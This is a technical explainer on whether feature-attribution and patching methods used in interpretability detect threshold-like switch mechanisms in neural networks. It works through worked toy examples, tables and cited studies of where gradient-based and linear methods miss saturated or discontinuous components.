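# Whether interpretability methods detect discrete, threshold-like mechanisms in trained neural networks

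## What a threshold-like mechanism is, and what it means to detect one

Interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, studies a network's parameters and its activations, the intermediate values it computes between input and output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the word "mechanism" for the activations and transformations that together produce a particular behaviour.

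A threshold-like mechanism, or switch, is a part of a network whose effect stays nearly constant over a range of its input and changes over a much narrower range. In a graded mechanism, by contrast, a little more input gives a little more output. The difference matters because many standard tools rely on gradients or other linear approximations. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that many gradient-based methods give only a first-order approximation of a component's importance, and sometimes a poor one. Such an approximation can easily fail for a switch, because the slope at one input is a poor guide to the switch's effect at other inputs.

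### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

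Barez and colleagues explain that, after many layers, the vector equals the starting vector plus everything the components have added to it. Because this is a plain sum, linear tools are a natural way to study it. The nonlinear steps are inside the components and in a normalisation step that rescales the vector along the way.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention head scores each pair of positions by multiplying a "query" vector from one with a "key" vector from the other. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The head's output is the weighted average of "value" vectors from the positions. According to *Tracr* (2023), a paper on transformers compiled from known programs, the softmax is the only nonlinearity in a head. Any switching that a head does on its own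 must therefore come from the softmax.

The feed-forward layer, also called an MLP, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies an activation function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each number between the two matrices belongs to one neuron. The original transformer used the activation function ReLU, max(0, z), which gives zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. GELU is a smoothed version of the same curve. Some newer models use gated variants, which multiply one projection of the vector by another. Others replace the feed-forward layer with a set of "experts", and a router picks a few of them for each token. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

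The gradient is the rate at which an output changes when some quantity in the network changes by a tiny amount. Researchers like to use gradients because a single backward pass computes them for all activations. Linearisation predicts the effect of a change by multiplying the gradient by the size of the change.

### Defining a switch by its response curve

Whether a component is a switch depends on its response curve, not its formula. The response curve plots the output against the size of a change made to an input or an internal activation.

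Biologists measure switches in cells this way, and their method carries over fairly well to neural networks. *Ultrasensitivity in signaling cascades revisited* (Altszyler, Ventura and colleagues, 2017) starts from the two input levels at which the output reaches 10% and 90% of its maximum. On an ordinary saturating curve, which biologists do not count as switch-like, the input has to rise 81-fold to get from the lower level to the upper one. The Hill coefficient is log 81 divided by the log of the actual ratio between the two levels, so it is 1 for the ordinary curve and 4 for a response that needs only a threefold rise.

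A ratio of input values works for concentrations, which are never negative. Activations can be negative, so a difference works better for networks. The width of the transition is the difference between the inputs at which the output has completed 10% and 90% of its rise. This width can be divided by the range over which the input naturally varies. A small fraction indicates a switch, though there is no agreed cut-off.

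The range of inputs a component naturally receives matters as much as the width of its transition. Altszyler and colleagues stress that a module inside a larger system may receive only part of the inputs it could respond to. If those inputs all fall on one side of the threshold, even a steep response curve is constant in practice. If they all fall inside the transition, the same curve gives a graded response with a large slope. Whether a component counts as threshold-like therefore depends on the inputs considered.

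A function of one variable puts numbers on this:

f(x) = sigmoid(k(x − 0.5)), for x between 0 and 1

Here sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises from 0 to 1, and k sets the steepness. We call the function a soft switch when k = 20 and a hard switch when k = 200. It rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over an interval of width 2 ln 9 / k, or about 4.4/k.

| Function | at x = 0 | at x = 0.45 | at x = 0.5 | at x = 1 | 10%–90% width |
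|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft switch, k = 20 | 0.00005 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.99995 | 0.22 |
| Hard switch, k = 200 | below 10^(−43) | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 1, to 43 decimals | 0.022 |
| Straight line, f(x) = x | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |

Both switches match the straight line to four decimal places at 0, 0.5 and 1, so someone who measured only those points could not tell the switches from the line or from each other. The switches score about 10 and 100 on the Hill scale.

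Sharpness is a matter of degree and depends on the size of the change in x. Moving x from 0.5 to 0.51 raises the hard switch's output from 0.5 to 0.88, but the soft switch's only to 0.55. If x moves by just 0.001, the hard switch's output also rises only to 0.55, almost exactly where its tangent would put it. The steepness k and the distance from the threshold enter the formula only as a product, so magnifying the hard switch tenfold around the threshold gives the same curve as the soft one. Any smooth switch is nearly linear over a small enough change. The claim that a component is a switch is therefore incomplete without a size of change, and the sensible size is how much x varies across ordinary inputs.

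A deep network can respond sharply even if no single part of it does, because when one component feeds another, their slopes multiply. Altszyler and colleagues derive a matching result for chains of reactions in cells, where the steepness of the whole chain is the product of each stage's average steepness over the part of its range that the chain uses. Feeding the output of the soft switch into a second soft switch narrows the transition from 0.22 to about 0.045.

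### Four shapes

ReLU's output is continuous but has a kink at z = 0, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. A single ReLU doesn't act as a full switch, because above the threshold its output keeps rising with its input. Two ReLUs can be combined into a full switch, as in 10 × [ReLU(x − 0.45) − ReLU(x − 0.55)], which stays at 0 up to x = 0.45, rises linearly, and stays at 1 from x = 0.55 on. The architecture doesn't supply this pairing, so the network has to learn it in training. A network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs is piecewise linear, with kinks at the boundaries between its linear regions.

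Softmax and the sigmoid saturate, so the gradient is close to zero at the ends of the curve even though a large change in the input would have a large effect. With two positions, the softmax weight on one of them is a sigmoid of the difference between their scores. An attention head that selects between two tokens therefore has the same form as the function f above, with the size of the weights acting as k. Attention becomes nearly all-or-nothing when one score is far enough ahead. *Sessa* (2026) proves that the top position receives at least a share 1 − δ of the attention if its scaled score leads the runner-up by ln((n − 1)/δ), where n is the number of positions. A lead of 4.6 is enough for 99% of the attention with two positions, and a lead of 11.5 is enough with a thousand.

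Larger queries and keys widen the gaps between attention scores, so training can make a head as sharp as the task requires. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves the converse, that a sharp head must have large weights. *Tropical Attention* (2025) argues that the gap between the top two scores often shrinks as the number of items grows. If so, a head that acts like a switch on a short text would become graded on a long one.

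A jump differs in kind from both, because it never becomes a slope at any magnification. Routers that keep only the top-scoring experts have such jumps. *ReMoE* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2024) gives the simplest case, in which a router keeps the better of two experts. When its weights move from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the values after selection go from (0.51, 0) to (0, 0.51), so one expert is replaced by the other while their weights are nearly equal. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the layer as smooth while the set of chosen experts stays the same, with jumps only where an active and an inactive expert tie. Exact ties take up no volume in the input space, but a thin band around them does, and inside that band a tiny change to the input can change which experts run.

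The choice of the next token is also a jump. Under greedy decoding, where the model always outputs the highest-scoring token, rounding error can change the choice. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports runs of a 7-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems under several computing configurations. Over 90% of the examples diverged at some point with 16-bit BF16 arithmetic, compared with 2.2% with 32-bit arithmetic. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) finds that one rounding step in a score can flip the choice at 5.6% to 10.8% of token positions, depending on the benchmark. Sampling smooths the jump only on average, because the probabilities change smoothly but each draw still gives a single token. Experimenters can avoid this jump by measuring logits instead of chosen tokens.

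The remaining shape, a plateau with a steep edge, is a property of many layers together rather than of any one formula. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved the residual stream in small steps from its value on one prompt to its value on a dissimilar one. The output barely changed near either end and jumped sharply in between, as if crossing from one stable region to another. Such plateaus can be found only by measurement, whereas the locations of ReLUs, softmaxes and routers are clear from the architecture.

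### Three senses of "detect"

Detecting a switch can mean finding the component that matters, working out which quantity it depends on and where its threshold lies, or recognising that it is a switch rather than a graded response. Sharkey and colleagues make a related distinction when they divide reverse engineering into taking a network apart, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions.

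Success in one sense doesn't guarantee success in the others. A method that gives x a high importance score for the function f has found the right variable, but a single number cannot specify both the threshold and the steepness, and the straight line could get the same score. Another method might return the rule "the output exceeds one half exactly when x exceeds 0.5". This rule is true of the soft switch, the hard switch and the straight line, but for the straight line the threshold comes entirely from the analyst's decision to ask a yes-or-no question. If a sweep of the input shows a flat stretch, a steep one and another flat one, that is good evidence of a switch somewhere in the network, but it doesn't show where the switch is.

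A failure in the sense of finding is a false negative, where the method scores a component that matters as unimportant. *Hide&Seek* (2026) reports an example on synthetic data, in which the sign of one "switch feature" divides the examples into two equal groups. INVASE, an earlier method, trains two networks together, one to select the important features of each example and one to predict from the selected features. It marked the switch feature as important in only about 51% of examples. This is probably because methods of this type set unselected features to zero, and the predictor can learn to treat that zero as a code for one of the two groups. Predictions then stay accurate when the switch feature is left out, so training doesn't discourage leaving it out. REAL-x, which trains its predictor separately, found the feature every time. A method can therefore miss a switch for reasons unrelated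 to a flat gradient.

### Sharp in the network, sudden in training

Sharpness is a property of a network with fixed weights, measured by varying an input. Suddenness is how quickly a behaviour appears as the weights change during training. Writers use words like "threshold" and "transition" for both, so it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

| | Learned gradually | Learned suddenly |
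|---|---|---|
| **Graded in the finished network** | A score that rises with the number of kind words in a review, and grows slowly more accurate | Modular addition by means of smooth waves |
| **Sharp in the finished network** | The edges of stable regions in language models | A rule that applies only above a fixed count, and that appears between two saved versions of a model |

The graded-and-gradual and sharp-and-sudden entries are hypothetical. The other two come from real networks. Modular addition is arithmetic on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Sharkey and colleagues recall a small transformer that does it with a Fourier strategy, which combines smooth waves and does not obviously need a cut-off. Yet networks trained on this task are the textbook case of grokking, a late and abrupt rise in accuracy on unseen examples. In the language models that Janiak and colleagues tested,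 by contrast, response curves were close to straight at random initialisation and steepened as training went on. Routers fit neither column because their jump exists before training starts.

### The two questions

If reports of switches, in any of the three senses, are scarce, current methods may be missing them, or trained networks may contain few. Counting published findings cannot distinguish between these explanations, because both predict few findings. Tests on networks with a switch planted by hand are more informative, because the switch is known to exist, so a failure to find it shows a limitation of the method. Response curves measured with large changes are also more informative, because they do not depend on a linear approximation. However, a planted switch may be easier or harder to find than one that training produces, and a large change can push a network into states that no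 ordinary input would cause.

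## Attributing an output to its inputs with gradients, path integrals and linear surrogates

Feature attribution methods score each input of a network, such as a pixel, a word or a table column, by its contribution to one particular output. We can work out each method's scores for the soft and hard switches, f(x) = sigmoid(k(x − 0.5)) with k = 20 and k = 200, because both functions are simple.

### The plain gradient

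The simplest score, saliency, is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Gradient times input multiplies this gradient by the input's value, which gives a linear prediction of how far the output would fall if the input were set to zero.

At x = 1 the soft switch has a gradient of about 0.0009, so the predicted fall is also 0.0009. The true fall is 1.000, about 1,100 times as much. At x = 0.5 the gradient is 5 and the predicted fall is 2.5, five times the true value of 0.5. Both errors are larger for the hard switch, where the prediction is too small by a factor of more than 10^41 at x = 1 and is 50 times the true value at x = 0.5. In all these cases the gradient correctly describes the effect of a tiny change in x, which at x = 1 is almost no effect, but it is a mistake to read the gradient as a measure of importance.

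In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) formalized this problem by requiring that a feature get a nonzero score whenever an input differs from a reference input only in that feature and the two outputs differ. Gradients break this rule even in a network with a single ReLU. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, so its gradient at x = 2 is zero even though its outputs at x = 0 and x = 2 differ. Attribution patching applies the same gradient approximation to internal activations.

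### Integrated gradients

The remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed is a path attribution called integrated gradients. It adds up the gradients along the straight line from a reference input x′, the baseline, to the actual input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα, with α running from 0 to 1

The scores of all the inputs sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness that follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. With only one input, its score must equal the whole change in the output, so integrated gradients should give both switches a score of 1.000 for the move from 0 to 1.

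In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, and the sum can miss the switch. The table shows the result of evaluating each gradient at the midpoint of its step.

| Steps | Soft switch, k = 20 | Hard switch, k = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | below 10^(−19) |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Two steps sample the soft switch at 0.25 and 0.75, where it is almost flat. Ten steps are enough for the soft switch but too few for the hard one, because the samples nearest its threshold are at 0.45 and 0.55. The sum approximates the path integral accurately once the 10%–90% transition spans about two steps, so a switch that is ten times as steep needs ten times as many steps.

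The sum can also overestimate the score. Sundararajan and colleagues' formula for the sum takes each gradient at the end of its step. With ten steps, one sample falls exactly on x = 0.5, where the hard switch has a slope of 50, so the score is 5.0 instead of 1.0.

They report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, and they advise users to check that the scores add up to the change in the output. A translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps, which they put down to its strong nonlinearity. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses similar numbers for more recent language models, with 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for a Qwen model. Even with 300 steps, a transition that takes up less than about 0.7% of the path can get a badly wrong score.

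The sum check reveals the error in the one-variable example, because 0.002 is not 1.000, but it can miss the error when there are two switches. For example, if the function is the hard switch applied to one input minus the hard switch applied to another, and both inputs move from 0 to 1, the correct scores are +1 and −1. Ten midpoint steps give +0.002 and −0.002. Both pairs sum to zero, so the check passes even though the method has missed both switches.

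More integration steps don't help with an exact jump. A function that is 0 below x = 0.5 and 1 above it has a gradient of zero everywhere except at the jump, where the gradient doesn't exist. The integral is therefore zero while the output changes by 1, so completeness fails. Sundararajan and colleagues state completeness for functions that are "differentiable almost everywhere", and a footnote adds that the function must be continuous everywhere. The step function meets the first condition but not the second. Networks made of ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling are continuous, but a router that picks the top-scoring experts is not.

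*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) reports the same problem in banks' forecasting models, where some inputs are grouped into buckets. It recommends leaving discrete changes out of the integral and scoring them with Shapley values, which need no gradient. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) instead integrates against a measure, which can put finite weight on a single point, so a jump still contributes to the attribution.

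The score also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is 0.6 and the input is 1, the hard switch is on at both ends of the path and its score is practically zero. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) presents a similar case as a failure of integrated gradients. The whole path lies where a ReLU is off, so the score is zero even though the output would respond just beyond the input. The effect is weaker for smooth functions such as GELU. It seems fairer to call the zero score correct for this path, since the output doesn't change between the baseline and the input. It becomes a false negative when someone reads it as evidence that the input doesn't matter.

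### Finite differences and Shapley values

DeepLIFT uses finite differences instead of gradients. It compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, and passes the differences back through the network layer by layer. This lets information through even where the curve is flat and the gradient is zero (*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, 2017). Applied to f as a single unit, with a reference of 0 and an input of 1, DeepLIFT gives a score of 1.000 at any steepness, without integration steps.

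The cost is that the scores depend on how the network is wired. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two networks that compute the same thresholded function:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks differ only in that the first subtracts the 1 after the first ReLU and the second subtracts it before. Both output 1 at x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1. With a reference of zero, DeepLIFT's basic rule gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network and 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

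Shapley values, which come from game theory, need only the network's outputs. All features start out absent and are added one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. With a single input feature, this is again f(x) minus the reference output, which can be computed even if f has an exact jump. SHAP is a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values.

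Shapley values still require a definition of an "absent" feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes between setting the feature to a fixed reference value, drawing it from a reference distribution, and drawing it from the data given the features that are present. For the hard switch with input x = 1, a fixed reference of 0 gives a score of 1, a fixed reference of 0.6 gives practically 0, and a reference drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 gives 0.5. Shapley values therefore avoid the problem with flat gradients, but they still depend on the choice of baseline.

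### A test on networks with known switches

*WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on 14 graph neural networks, which take a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds. All the weights were set by hand so that each network detects one chemical motif, which means the atoms that should get the credit are known. The networks are logical circuits that use ReLUs for thresholds and products for AND. Each network has two alternative final stages, one that lets the output keep growing and one that saturates and always outputs exactly 0 or 1 on ordinary molecules.

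They evaluated the ranking of atoms using AUROC, the probability that a motif atom scores higher than an atom outside the motif. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Mean AUROC, unsaturated output | Mean AUROC, saturated output |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.987 | 0.989 |

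The two gradient scores collapse, as the calculation for f at x = 1 predicts. Integrated gradients scored almost perfectly overall, but for one motif it ranked the atoms imperfectly in about 15% of molecules. Matuszek and colleagues traced these errors to a unit that switches on partway along the path. The unit detects a nitrogen with at least four carbon neighbours. When integrated gradients scales all features by α, a nitrogen with exactly four gives this unit the value ReLU(4α³ − 3), which is zero until α reaches about 0.91. Just above that point, every neighbouring carbon increases the unit's value, including one outside the motif. The gradient for that carbon spikes near α = 0.98, so it gets credit even though removing it from the real molecule wouldn't change the network's answer.

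Matuszek and colleagues then built a network to make this problem worse, adding layers that pass signals between neighbouring atoms without changing any decision on ordinary molecular inputs. Integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in 7.6% of molecules, compared with all 9,999 for the plain network that detects the same motif. The two networks agree on real molecules but differ on the scaled-down inputs along the integration path. Matuszek and colleagues caution that hand-built networks can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in trained networks.

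Sampled Shapley values performed worst on large motifs. For the largest, they ranked the atoms perfectly in only 3 of 22 molecules, and more samples improved the results. A likely reason is that an AND over many inputs turns on only when the last input is added, so each sampled order credits a single input and the averages converge slowly.

### Correct shares, hidden rule

A method can find the right atoms without finding the rule that joins them. Consider, for example, two functions of the inputs x₁ and x₂. A soft AND, sigmoid(20(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)), is on only if both inputs are 1, and a soft OR, sigmoid(20(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)), is on if at least one is. The actual input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0).

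| Function | Output at (0, 0) | Output at (1, 0) or (0, 1) | Output at (1, 1) | Score of each input | Effect of setting x₁ back to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Average of x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each input 0.5 in every row. For the AND, x₁ contributes 0 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, which averages to 0.5. For the OR, it contributes 1 if added first and 0 if added second, so the average is the same. The equal split is fair because the two inputs play identical roles. But a function with no threshold gets the same scores, and removing x₁ has a different effect in each of the three cases.

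Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also divide the credit differently when the inputs are unequal. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂), a graded version of AND, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients credits x₁ with the whole output because x₁ is smaller than x₂ all along the path, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective, and they acknowledge that integrated gradients doesn't address interactions between inputs or the network's logic.

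### What complete and linear methods cannot settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general version of this problem, covering every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores sum to the output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone.

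In this setting, the user sees only the attribution and wants to know how the output would respond if one feature moved within a distance δ of its current value, for instance whether the output would rise or fall, or whether it would change at all. The user applies a rule to the attribution to choose between two candidate behaviours. Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the rule answers correctly under each candidate, taken over the worst model of that kind. The main theorem is that specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity for any two candidates and any rule, a bound that a coin flip already attains.

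The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The feature can take values beyond the neighbourhood on both sides, and the baseline puts some weight out there.
- The class of models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with a simple piecewise-linear continuation elsewhere. Reasonably sized ReLU networks satisfy this.

The proof keeps the model fixed near the input and changes it farther away to give the attribution any chosen value. Three functions of one variable illustrate the idea, with a baseline of 0, an input of x = 1 and a neighbourhood that extends down to 0.9. As x moves from 1 to 0.9, a hard switch with its threshold at 0.5 stays at 1, the straight line f(x) = x falls by 0.1, and a hard switch with its threshold at 0.95 falls from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients gives all three a score of 1.000, to three decimals. A score of 0 can also mislead. A function that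 turns on at 0.3 and off again at 0.95 scores 0 because its output is the same at 0 and at 1, but moving the input from 1 to 0.9 would turn it on.

*Impossibility Theorems* also proves that the plain gradient shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change to an input. The gradient and integrated gradients are therefore useful for different questions.

The theorem concerns the worst model in a class, so it leaves open whether attribution methods also fail on ordinarily trained networks. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied single features of test examples by up to 10% of their range and tested whether the attributions predicted the network's response. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of the experiments. The gradient and LIME, which fits a linear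 model around the input, did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method beat guessing by much on images. They computed integrated gradients with only 20 steps, so numerical error may have contributed to its poor results. That error can't explain the SHAP results, because SHAP uses no gradients.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the theorem is unsurprising, because a linear summary of a highly nonlinear model is bound to be poor. This objection seems overstated, since the counterexamples need only a couple of linear pieces away from the input. *Sum-of-Parts* also proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones. For the soft AND, a score of 1 for the pair would at least show that the two inputs act together.

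Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model many times. They prove a guarantee for the task of telling whether the output is zero throughout an interval of length δ or reaches at least ε somewhere in it. If the model's slope never exceeds L, then n evaluations at random points detect the effect with probability at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n, with no false positives. For an effect of 0.5 on an interval of length 1, a 90% chance of detection takes 11 evaluations for functions as steep as the soft switch (maximum slope 5) and 114 for functions as steep as the hard switch (maximum slope 50). The formula allows for a narrow spike, so a switch that stays on past its threshold is easier to find. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features in the paper's example.

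### Linear surrogates

A linear surrogate is a linear model fitted to a network's outputs. LIME fits one around a single input by sampling points near it and giving closer points more weight, then reports the model's coefficients. Because LIME uses no gradients, it can in principle detect a jump in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the samples may not reach beyond the flat part of the function.

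The objection is easy to check with a simplified LIME that samples evenly within a distance w of the input and fits a straight line. For the hard switch, the fitted slope depends on w as much as on the switch itself. At x = 1, the slope is almost 0 when w = 0.4, because every sample lies above the threshold, and 0.56 when w = 1. At x = 0.5, it is 7.4 when w = 0.1 and 1.5 when w = 0.5.

The standard version of LIME for tables first sorts each feature into bins, which adds a complication. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) derives its coefficients exactly for several kinds of model, including ones that are constant inside a box and zero outside, and shows that for some window sizes a coefficient can cancel to zero. A poor fit by the surrogate is not evidence of a switch, because *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) shows that tabular LIME generally has a local error above zero even when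 the explained model is linear.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measures the fit over the whole range of inputs. His linearity score is the share of the variance in the network's output that the best linear surrogate captures:

λ = 1 − (mean squared difference between network and surrogate) / (variance of the network's output)

In his synthetic test, a network learned the function x·sin(x) plus a little noise, for x between −4 and 4. The network fitted the data well, with an R² of 0.98, but its linearity score was −0.01, so the surrogate explained nothing. The best straight line is flat because the function takes the same value at x and −x.

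The score therefore detects nonlinearity in general, not switches specifically. An exact step in the middle of an evenly spread input has λ = 0.75, and the hard and soft switches have λ = 0.76 and 0.88. All three score as far more linear than the smooth wave. The position of the threshold affects the score more than its sharpness does. If a step is on for a fraction p of evenly spread inputs, λ = 3p(1 − p), which falls to 0.14 for a switch that only 5% of inputs turn on.

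The part of a network's output that a linear surrogate misses can be important even when the linearity score is high. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, Eshbaugh's network had a linearity score of 0.92. It predicted costs with an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the data and only 0.67 for the surrogate. The network's advantage therefore came from the 8% of variance that the surrogate missed.

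## Patching internal components and its linear shortcut

Input attributions can show that an output depends on a particular word or pixel, but they don't show which part of the network does the switching. Activation patching looks for that part by changing activations inside the network. It starts from two prompts that differ in one controlled respect. In a common test task, indirect object identification (IOI), a language model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The corrupted prompt swaps a name so that the right answer changes. The experimenter runs the network on both prompts, then reruns it on the clean prompt with one activation set to its value on the corrupted prompt:

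effect of n = M(clean run with n at its corrupted value) − M(clean run)

Here n is the component, and M is a single number that summarizes the output, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Patching in this direction is called noising. Denoising instead puts clean values into a corrupted run.

Activation patching uses no gradients, so flat gradients don't hinder it. Suppose that x is an internal activation that equals 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and that the rest of the network computes the sigmoid switch f. Patching x then changes the output by −1.00 for the soft switch, the hard switch and an exact jump. A straight line would give the same result, because the method measures only the two ends of the response curve. Activation patching can therefore find a component that matters, but recognising a switch requires testing intermediate values.

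Patching takes a lot of computation because every component at every token position needs its own forward pass, and a reliable average needs many prompt pairs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in the language model Chinchilla 70B. Rerunning the model that many times is impractical, so researchers need a faster way to choose which components to patch.

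### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces each rerun with a linearisation:

estimate for n = (corrupted value of n − clean value of n) · ∂M/∂n

The gradient comes from the clean run. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies all the gradients, so the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of components.

The formula is gradient times input with the corrupted activation instead of zero as the baseline, so it fails on the soft switch at x = 1 in the same way. It estimates a change of −0.0009, when the true change is −1.00. If only one of the two values lies on a flat part of the curve, the estimate also depends on the direction of patching. With a clean value of 1 and a corrupted value of 0.5, noising uses the gradient on the plateau and almost entirely misses the switch's effect, predicting −0.0005 instead of −0.5.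 Denoising uses the gradient at the threshold and overestimates the effect fivefold, predicting +2.5 instead of +0.5.

A poor choice of M can also create a point where the gradient is zero. KL divergence, which measures how far the patched output distribution is from the clean one, is at its minimum of zero in the unpatched clean run. Its gradient there is therefore zero for every component, so attribution patching scores them all as unimportant. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoided this problem by using task-specific measures such as logit differences.

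Syed and colleagues applied attribution patching to circuits, the subnetworks that carry out particular tasks. They scored the connections between components, kept the highest-scoring ones, and compared the result with circuits from earlier studies. On two of three tasks, this recovered the circuits better than ACDC, a slower method based on activation patching. However, it estimated the size of the effects poorly. On one task, completing Python documentation with a small model, the R² between estimated and true effects was only 0.27. They also concluded that the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects.

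Circuit recovery can still work well because it depends more on the order of the scores than on their size. For the most overestimated connections, Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. The response started steeply and then levelled off, so the initial slope exaggerated the total effect, but such a connection still ranks near the top. A saturated switch ranks near the bottom because its response is flat at first and steep only later. Comparing the recovered circuit with a reference circuit might not reveal that the switch was missed, because the reference circuits are also imperfect, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge.

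### Saturated attention and AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues studied these false negatives in Pythia language models with up to 12 billion parameters and found many among the queries and keys of attention heads. If one key changes and everything else stays fixed, the attention weight on its position follows a sigmoid of the score, like f. Changing a query shifts the scores of all positions at once, so the curve can be more complicated, but it can still have plateaus. A head that already gives nearly all its attention to one token is on such a plateau, so the gradient with respect to its query is close to zero, even though replacing the query could move the attention to another token.

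Their remedy is to compute the softmax exactly and linearise only what comes after it. For a query, the procedure has three steps:

1. Combine the corrupted query with the clean keys and compute the new attention weights.
2. Subtract the clean attention weights.
3. Multiply the difference by the gradient of M with respect to the attention weights.

If f is the attention weight and the rest of the network is linear, this gives −1.00 for both the soft and the hard switch. Keys are slightly harder to handle because one key affects the attention from many positions. Implemented efficiently, the correction for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. On a factual prompt about Barcelona and Spain, the correction accounted for most of the improvement in the ranking of attention components in Pythia-12B.

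A second type of false negative comes from cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the effect through one later layer is −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. If linearisation overstates the second effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total falls to 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

GradDrop, the second part of AtP\*, breaks up such cancellations. It blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recomputes every estimate, and averages their absolute values. In the example, blocking the later layer leaves an estimate of 1.00, which raises the average in a 12-layer network from 0.01 to about 0.10. This equals the true effect only by coincidence. GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer.

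The evidence for cancellation is reasonable but limited. Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons whose effects plain attribution patching badly underestimated and GradDrop recovered. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected under cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. GradDrop also helps less when researchers average over many prompt pairs, because the cancellations tend to be specific to a prompt.

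AtP\* removes the saturation error only at the first softmax after a query or key. If patching the same query pushes a neuron or head in a later layer across its threshold, the method still approximates that change linearly.

### Checking a shortlist

Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates only to rank components. The experimenter then measures each component's true effect with activation patching, starting at the top of the ranking. This removes false positives, because the measured effect replaces any inflated estimate. In the denoising example above, the estimate of 2.5 would be replaced by the measured effect of 0.5.

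Verification does not help with a component below the cut-off. The soft switch with an estimate of 0.0009 ranks below every component with an accurate estimate of 0.001, although its true effect is a thousand times as large as theirs. Finding it by verification means continuing down the list until the estimates reach 0.0009, which could take as many reruns as patching every component. Underestimates are therefore much harder to correct in practice than overestimates, and the error for a saturated switch is nearly always an underestimate.

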